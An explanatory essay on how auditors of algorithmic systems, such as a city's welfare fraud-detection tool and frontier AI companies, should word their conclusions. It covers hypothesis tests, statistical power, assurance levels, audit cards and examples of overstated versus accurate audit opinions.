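Insurers have a reason to look beyond past payouts, because hidden errors can lead to one very large claim. The Dutch student-grant agency used its flawed selection rule for 11 years before the minister announced €61 million in compensation. To avoid such a surprise, an insurer could refuse to cover the welfare tool unless the city kept checking unflagged claims at random and shared the results.

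## Wording the auditor's conclusion

An insurer or a city council may read only the last page of an audit, so the auditor's conclusion must not go beyond the evidence. The auditor's starting assumptions partly determine how much evidence a conclusion needs.

### Choosing what to presume

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the procedure statisticians use to decide whether data contradict a starting assumption. The auditor works through four steps:

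1. Choose a presumption, either that the system meets the standard or that it doesn't. The auditor gives it up only if the evidence strongly contradicts it.
2. State how the evidence arises, for example that the cases are a random sample of all claims.
3. Set a threshold for how often the test may reject a presumption that is true. Many researchers use 5 per cent.
4. Gather the evidence and apply the rule.

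An auditor who presumes compliance can err by failing a system that meets the standard (a false alarm) or passing one that doesn't (a miss). With the same evidence, a stricter threshold for failing a system produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

The presumption also determines who must prove their case. Suppose the city says its tool catches at least half of all wrong claims. The table applies both presumptions to the earlier ranges for the 10,000 claims.

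| Evidence | Share of wrong claims caught | Presuming the city is right | Presuming the city is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims only | 3% to 100% | Claim stands | Claim not proved |
| Plus 300 random checks | 44% to 82% | Claim stands | Claim not proved |
| Plus 1,200 random checks | 53% to 72% | Claim stands | Claim proved |

In the first two rows, the presumption alone decides the verdict. A city presumed compliant also has no reason to pay for random checks, since they could only hurt its case. Cen and Alur make a similar point about New York's hiring law, which requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying what the auditor should presume. They argue that an employer presumed compliant does best by handing over as little data as possible. They add that a test can yield statistically significant evidence against a presumption but never in favour of it, so an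 auditor who presumes compliance can't produce a "significant" finding that a tool is fair.

### When "no bias found" means a weak test

Suppose a tool flags 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and an auditor samples 50 of each. With a 5 per cent significance threshold, the test has about a 29 per cent chance of detecting the gap. With 200 of each, the chance is about 80 per cent, and with 500 it is about 99 per cent.

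In the small sample, the auditor might find that the tool flagged 5 of the 50 men and 8 of the 50 women. The auditor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", but many readers would take this to mean the tool treats men and women alike. The 95 per cent range for the gap runs from 7 percentage points against men to 19 points against women. An auditor who reports that range, and says how large a gap the test could have detected, is much less likely to mislead readers.

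Showing that a gap is small takes more evidence. Even if the tool flagged exactly 10 per cent of both groups, the auditor would need about 280 people from each to have an even chance of showing that the rate for women was less than 5 percentage points higher.

Cen and Alur warn that repeated tests raise the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a fair tool, each with a 5 per cent significance threshold, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore report how many tests were run, including those that found nothing.

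### Four levels of assurance

A hypothesis test takes the evidence as given, but an auditor may also doubt whether the company has shown everything relevant. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier AI companies. Each level indicates how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company.

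| Level | Typical length | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a little non-public information | No glaring faults, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's word |
| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | A partial view inside key systems, internal records, staff interviews | The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that unsampled areas are similar and nobody is actively deceiving them |
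| 3. High | Several years | A full view of every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, barring sophisticated deception or flaws unknown to the whole industry |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | The conclusion should hold even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat |

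They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope they want from level 2 up as the most expansive known in the literature.

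None of the four levels would by itself support a statement that outputs are valid when nobody has the correct answers. Suppose the city's tool underwent the strictest audit. The auditor could be almost certain that the city's records were genuine and complete, but those records would still contain no findings for the 9,000 unflagged claims. A high level would help with a related worry, that the city has investigated more claims than it admits and is withholding the results.

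Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to use tests that measure what they claim to measure. Their examples of conclusions, though, concern things an auditor can check, such as whether a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack or whether a company followed its own release procedure. When experienced caseworkers disagree about case summaries, even an auditor with unlimited access could establish only how often those experts agreed. An auditor should therefore report the assurance level and the evidence for validity separately, since readers could easily mistake "high assurance" for "high accuracy".

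### Reporting what the auditor had and lacked

Readers also need to know how the auditor worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting this. The form covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

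Researchers checked 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, but only seven described the evaluators' access or resources. Three disclosed how the organisation had selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contract terms, mostly for people hired to provide a human comparison. None of the 20 specified what would make its findings out of date. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role.

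A complete audit card can still describe a poor audit. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly a report disclosed its methods, so an unreviewed report could earn full marks if it explained why nobody had reviewed it. They also accept that readers can't easily verify the information on a card. Still, an honest card for the welfare tool would have to list the missing outcomes among its limitations, where an insurer could find them.

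*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for examining a system and reporting the result. A third party is defined as anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, so a contracted auditor qualifies. The assessor interviews people ranging from senior managers to those the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the process and the results of each stage of the work separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system receives one of four ratings. One is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and the other three range from falling short of baseline expectations to meeting best practice.

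The researchers tried the procedure on a private firm's abandoned tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed 11 people across the two cases. The procedure helped identify problems with both tools. A designer of the tagging tool said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing tool could not find out how it affected people. Six outside experts mostly thought that trained assessors could use the procedure, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

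These tests provide little evidence of validity, because the researchers collected no performance data, training data or documentation for either tool. They tested the interviews but not the half of the procedure that grades results. The ratings also need a clearer rule for answers that nobody has. An assessor who saw every record the city holds might reasonably report "adequate access", even though nobody can tell from those records how many wrong claims the tool missed. It would be safer to rate access separately for each question.

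### Two opinions on the same tool

Suppose an auditor has the findings for the 1,000 flagged claims and for 300 unflagged claims chosen at random. An overstated opinion might read:

> The auditor had full access to the design and training data of the city's fraud-detection tool. The tool is 91 per cent accurate, identifies most fraudulent claims and shows no evidence of bias.

A more accurate one would be:

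> The evidence neither confirms nor refutes the city's claim that version 4.2 of its tool flags at least half of all wrong claims. Of 10,000 claims scored in September 2026, the tool flagged 1,000, and city investigators found 300 of those wrong. The auditor's staff checked a random sample of 300 unflagged claims and found 6 wrong. The tool therefore caught an estimated 62 per cent of wrong claims (95 per cent range: 44 to 82). Nobody has checked the other 8,700 unflagged claims. The estimate assumes that the investigators and the auditor's staff judged the claims correctly. The auditor reached no conclusion about deliberate fraud or differences between groups. This opinion lapses on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the city changes the model, the cut-off or the benefit rules.

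The 91 per cent accuracy figure agrees with the evidence but is badly misleading. The auditor estimates that the tool sorted 9,120 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But only about 480 claims were wrong, so a tool that flagged no claims would have been 95 per cent accurate.

"Fraudulent" is unsupported because the investigators counted honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. "Most" goes too far because the range extends below half. The accurate opinion avoids both errors by stating the exact claim under test, and it should also make clear who chose that claim. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Ernst & Young noted in its audit of Facebook that many of the legal obligations depended on Facebook's own benchmarks or definitions.

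An auditor may find "no evidence of bias" because the sample is too small to reveal it, as with the small sample of men and women. For instance, the 300 random checks include too few claimants with disabilities to show how often the tool misses wrong claims among them. The auditor would accurately say that they reached no conclusion, much as the auditors of pymetrics said that they had not tested whether its games predict job performance.

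An accurate opinion states that outcomes are missing for the unflagged claims and that the auditor assumes investigators correctly judged the claims they investigated. Citing "full access" to the design and training data instead would sound reassuring but give readers no information about the unflagged claims.

The overstated opinion has no version number or date, so the city could keep quoting it after replacing the model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. The one-year limit in the accurate opinion is a judgement, since the September claims don't show how long the result will last. A city whose claimants or rules change quickly would need a shorter limit.

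### When to decline

An auditor should decline to answer a question if no realistic audit result would have changed the answer. Without the random checks, the auditor should give no opinion on the share of wrong claims caught, but could still report that 70 per cent of flagged claims were in order.

Auditors also have to decline to give a conclusion when they can't trust the records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments. Most auditors found this duty easy to check, but X's auditor gave "no conclusion" because it could not verify that the company had kept the documents, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The article also counts four cases in which auditors disclaimed an overall opinion, all for companies under active investigation by the European Commission.

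The auditor's conclusion should depend on why the evidence is missing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. That inference would be fair if the city had investigated the unflagged claims and was hiding the results, but unfair if it had never investigated them.

An auditor who declines to answer one question can still answer others. The European Commission's rules for platform audits require a conclusion on each obligation before the overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so that opinion can lose much of the detail. Google (2025) complains that its services received negative opinions even though the auditor found that it had complied with 94 per cent of the audited obligations. Compact (2026) reports that in the second year of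 audits, 79 per cent of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive, yet 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion and only one a fully positive one. Google has an obvious interest in a gentler rule, and the 94 per cent figure doesn't show how serious the other 6 per cent are. But its complaint is a good reason to publish the separate conclusions alongside the overall opinion.

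### Advertised approval or silence

An organisation can use even a carefully limited opinion as advertising. The city could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had examined its tool, and few people would look up the range. At least one vendor of hiring software has overstated its bias audit. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assurance for "performative compliance", and suggest publishing the reports regularly so that customers and the public can put pressure on those organisations.

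Refusing to give any opinion would prevent this, but then the public would not learn that 700 of the 1,000 people whose claims the tool flagged had done nothing wrong. The city could also hire a more obliging auditor without anyone knowing that the first had refused.

A limited opinion is usually the better choice, provided the auditor keeps some control over how the city uses it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The contract could also let the auditor publicly correct misleading advertisements. Putting the unanswered question in the first sentence, as the accurate opinion does, helps because a newspaper is most likely to quote that sentence. If the city won't accept such terms, or its records can't be trusted, the auditor should refuse and publish the reason.
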